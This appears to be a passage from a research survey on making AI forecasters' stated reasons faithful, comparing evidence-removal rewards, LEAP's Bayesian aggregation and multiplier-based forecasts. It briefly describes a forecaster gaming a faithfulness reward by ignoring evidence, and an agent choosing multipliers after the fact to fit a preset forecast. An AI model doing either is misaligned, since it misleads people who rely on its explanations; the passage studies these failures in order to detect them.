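Researchers could apply the method to a forecaster by combining it with evidence removal. In the earlier made-up example, removing a court calendar lowers the forecast from 80% to 69%. If the rationale doesn't mention the calendar, an observer will probably predict that the forecast stays at 80%, for a squared error of 0.0121. If it mentions that the calendar added about ten points, the observer can predict 70%, for an error of 0.0001. The reward would be the negative of this error.

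Because of sampling noise, this would take many runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, the noise in one run without the calendar adds 0.0144 to the expected error, which is more than the rationale can reduce it by. Averaging ten runs cuts the added error to about 0.0014, but the researchers would need ten runs for every article they removed.

Researchers would also need to keep rewarding accuracy. Hase and Potts's training lowered accuracy on the tasks by one or two percentage points, and they think adding a reward for correct answers would fix this. The risk is greater for a forecaster, because it can make itself predictable by ignoring its evidence. A forecaster that gave the base rate on every question, and said that it always does, would earn a perfect faithfulness reward. Sun and colleagues found that training on one measure of faithfulness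 doesn't reliably improve the others, so researchers should judge the result with a test that wasn't used in the reward.

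## Forecasters that compute the probability from their stated reasons

A developer can have the model judge each item of evidence separately and calculate the forecast from those judgments with a formula, instead of auditing free text. Anyone can then see how much each item contributed, but undisclosed influences can still affect the model's judgments. It isn't clear whether this method makes forecasts more accurate, since the formula did better than the alternative in one study and worse in another.

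The idea predates language models. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) proposed that people judge each piece of data and a computer combine the judgments with Bayes' theorem. *BIRD* (2024) instead uses a language model's rough judgments to set the numbers in an explicit Bayesian network.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a merger will close this year and then reads three (made-up) reports. It gives each one a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report would be to appear if the merger were going to close than if it weren't. Each ratio multiplies the odds, so its logarithm adds to the log-odds:

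ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + Σ ln LRᵢ

Here p₀ is the starting probability, or prior, and LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of report i. The log-odds start at −0.85 and end at −0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 39%.

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator comments favourably | 2 | +0.69 | 24% |
| Shareholders approve | 1.5 | +0.41 | 30% |
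| Competitor sues | 0.5 | −0.69 | 56% |

The regulator's comment and the lawsuit have equal and opposite effects on the log-odds. But dropping the comment lowers the forecast by 15 percentage points, while dropping the lawsuit raises it by 17. The log-odds are better for comparing reports, because the amount each report adds or subtracts doesn't depend on the others.

### How LEAP works

LEAP, the system by Chen and colleagues, applies this method to evidence that an agent has already collected. It begins with a prior. If the quantity has a reliable history, as a share price does, the software computes the prior from that history. Otherwise, the model usually supplies one without seeing any evidence.

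The model then reads each item in a separate call, which contains the question but no other evidence and no running total. It reports which answers the item supports or opposes, and names the item's underlying source. A fixed table converts these labels into numbers. For instance, on questions where several answers can be true, strong support means the item has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is true and a 15% chance if it isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 5.67, enough to raise a 50% forecast to 85%.

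Before adding up the results, LEAP keeps one item from each source and gives direct evidence more weight than background. It also assesses each item several times and shrinks the item's effect if the assessments differ. The software measures an item's influence by dropping it and recomputing the forecast.

One question was which team would win the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship. When the model read all the evidence in one prompt, it gave Portugal the highest probability, 33%. LEAP gave Georgia 80%, and Georgia won. The official tournament page had added 36 points to Georgia's probability, and a list of the semi-finalists had subtracted 8.

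The recomputation needs no new model calls, so sampling noise can't create a false shift, as it could in the removal test on Eternis-Forecaster. But the recomputation can overstate how much the forecast depended on an item. If LEAP discarded a second article from the same source, dropping the first doesn't restore the second. If the search had missed the first article, the second would have taken its place, and the forecast might have barely moved.

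### Accuracy compared with ordinary prompting

Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 questions, 157 of them forecasts and the rest research puzzles. With all five models tested, LEAP picked the right answer 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points more often than a single prompt containing the same evidence. Brier scores improved clearly for Grok 4.20 Fast and GPT-5.4 mini and slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, but were level or slightly worse for the other two.

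They ran further comparisons with GPT-5.4 mini on 60 of the questions.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One prompt, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated readings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Without repeated readings, LEAP still scored better than the single prompt with the same prior while using fewer tokens (5,869 against 6,521 per question), so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The full system used about 11,500 tokens per question. Without its prior, LEAP was no better than ordinary prompting.

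These Brier scores are useful only for comparing the methods. Under the paper's formula, giving four options 25% each would score 0.19, which is better than LEAP's score, so the reported scores may be on a different scale. The sample of sixty questions is also small.

### When the model still writes the number

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy describes a forecaster that keeps a written record of its beliefs. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model rewrites the record after each search, for up to ten steps. This process resembles Bayesian updating, but no formula computes the probability from the evidence. The model writes both, as it does in an ordinary rationale.

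In the earlier "Gulf of America" example, one run's forecast fell by 37 points at the last step. The stated reason was a concern that WorldAtlas.com used static map images, which take years to update. That is a good reason to lower the forecast, but the record contains no explanation for the size of the drop.

Keeping the record improved some forecasts. Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Keeping the record raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4.

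Murphy also tested a version that calculates the number, using the same evidence on 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were Yes, and separately if it were No. The formula was

LR = (rating if Yes + 0.5) / (rating if No + 0.5)

so ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.43. The best calculated version scored 65.7 on the index, compared with 70.4 for the written probabilities and 63.1 for the prior alone. In Brier scores, that is 0.117, 0.088 and 0.136. The best version also raised every ratio to the power of 0.35, which turns 2.43 into 1.36. Murphy chose that power on the same 80 questions, which favours the calculated version, and it still lost.

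Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio was worse, and the answers often had the wrong sign. With the wrong sign, the forecast's breakdown would list evidence for Yes as evidence for No. It would still accurately show how the forecaster calculated the probability, even though the calculation was wrong.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chen and colleagues compared their formula with a model that read everything at once, while Murphy compared his with an agent that revised its forecast as it searched. LEAP's questions also cover single items, whereas Murphy's ratings covered everything a search returned.

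The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* falls between these designs. One agent calculates a base probability, lists factors that the base leaves out and gives each an odds multiplier. Code then computes the final probability from these numbers. With GPT-5.4, this improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket questions and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Most of the benefit may come from the base probability and the more focused research. When the agent used the same structure but chose the final probability itself, it scored 0.082 on 37 events, against 0.076 with the formula, a difference too small to be conclusive on so few events.

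Telling a model to do the Bayesian reasoning in its own text is not a substitute for computing the probability from its stated reasons. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, that instruction worsened the Brier score by 0.03 across four older models.

### Where the ratios come from

The same GPT-5.4 system forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. It calculated a base probability of 23.6% from the overnight price of $296.71 and the shares' recent volatility. It then applied multipliers of 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for good earnings and a buyback. The result was 19%, and the shares closed below $300. Three research agents that wrote ordinary rationales gave 43%, 45% and 75%.

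A reader can reproduce this calculation, which is an advantage over the other three reports. But the agent justified the 0.78 multiplier only by calling the effect moderate and citing the share's recent closes. A multiplier of 0.6 or 0.9 would fit that description about as well, and would give 15% or 21%.

Because one agent writes the whole report, it could also settle on 19% first and then choose multipliers that produce it, in which case the explanation would be false even though the arithmetic was right. Researchers could test for this by giving the agent a different base probability with the same evidence. If the multipliers change to bring the forecast back to 19%, the agent is choosing them to fit the forecast. Dropping a factor from the calculation is also a weak removal test here, because the agent had already read about the futures when it chose the other multipliers.

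LEAP's separate calls make it much harder for the model to choose ratios that produce a particular final probability, since it is never shown the total. But every call includes the question, so an initial guess at the answer can affect every judgment. Suppose five items are neutral, and the guess leads the model to give each a ratio of 1.2. Each ratio looks plausible alone, but together they raise a 30% prior to 52%.

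A similar problem affects concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts and then compute a prediction from those scores alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its score for how aggressive the tumour looks may also encode whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the named concepts. A doctor who corrects the score then changes the recommendation for the wrong reason. Simple yes-or-no scores prevent this if the developers train them separately from the final prediction. LEAP's coarse labels should also leave less room for hidden information than multipliers that can take any value, although a hunch can still change a label from "neutral" to "support".

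The table that converts labels into numbers is also a choice. When Chen and colleagues halved the strength of all the evidence, the Brier score worsened only from 0.206 to 0.217, and when they doubled it, the score worsened to 0.214. In the merger example, halving would move the forecast from 39% to 34%, and doubling would move it to 49%. A test of this size is barely enough to show which setting is best, so a forecast can depend heavily on a constant that has nothing to do with the evidence.

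### Repeated reports

If a second outlet copies the regulator's comment and the formula counts it again, the merger forecast rises from 39% to 56%. Duplication can hide an article's influence in removal tests, but here each copy appears to contribute, even though the second adds no information.

LEAP avoids double counting by counting each source once, but that can discard evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how far three agreeing reports from one source should raise a 50% forecast when each report is right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are independent, they count as three reports and should raise the forecast to 86%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 1.7 reports and should raise it to 74%. They count as a single report, which should raise it to 65%, only if they are always right or wrong together.

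They also told models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Applying the rule produces almost exactly that much error by itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. The prompts stated how the reports depended on one another, but news articles don't, so a real forecaster would have to estimate that dependence.

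*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that even the way a system divides its material affects the weights. If one article contains three facts in favour of an answer, LEAP's table can raise a 50% forecast to 85%. If three unrelated articles contain one such fact each, the table can raise it to 99.5% before LEAP's other adjustments.

An item of evidence can also repeat information already in the prior. When LEAP forecast the daily high of Apple's shares on January 23, 2026, it built the prior from the last seven highs and centred it on $250.74. It then counted the previous day's high, also $250.74, as separate evidence. This moved the central forecast by only $0.15, but it also made the forecast more certain, cutting the standard deviation from about $6.40 to $5.70. The contribution reported to the reader includes only the $0.15 shift.

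### Missing items and the starting point

A formula can show only the contributions of the items entered into it. In an audit of GPT-5.4's stock forecasts, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* found that news of a ceasefire with Iran had driven much of a market rally. The agent often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summary but listed it as a factor in only about half of the forecasts. In the other half, the report doesn't show whether the news had no effect or influenced the multipliers for other factors.

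In the same audit, a language model judged 73% of the factors to point in the right direction and 66% to have about the right size, with overstatement much more common than understatement. It made these judgments after the outcomes were known, so they may partly reflect hindsight.

The prior can leave even more unexplained. With the same three merger reports, raising the prior from 30% to 50% raises the forecast from 39% to 60% without changing any listed contribution to the log-odds. When LEAP's prior comes from a model that has seen no evidence, the prior may reflect a base rate, a general impression or, in a test on past events, a memory of the outcome. Asking the model to explain its prior would produce another free-text rationale, which researchers would have to test like any other.
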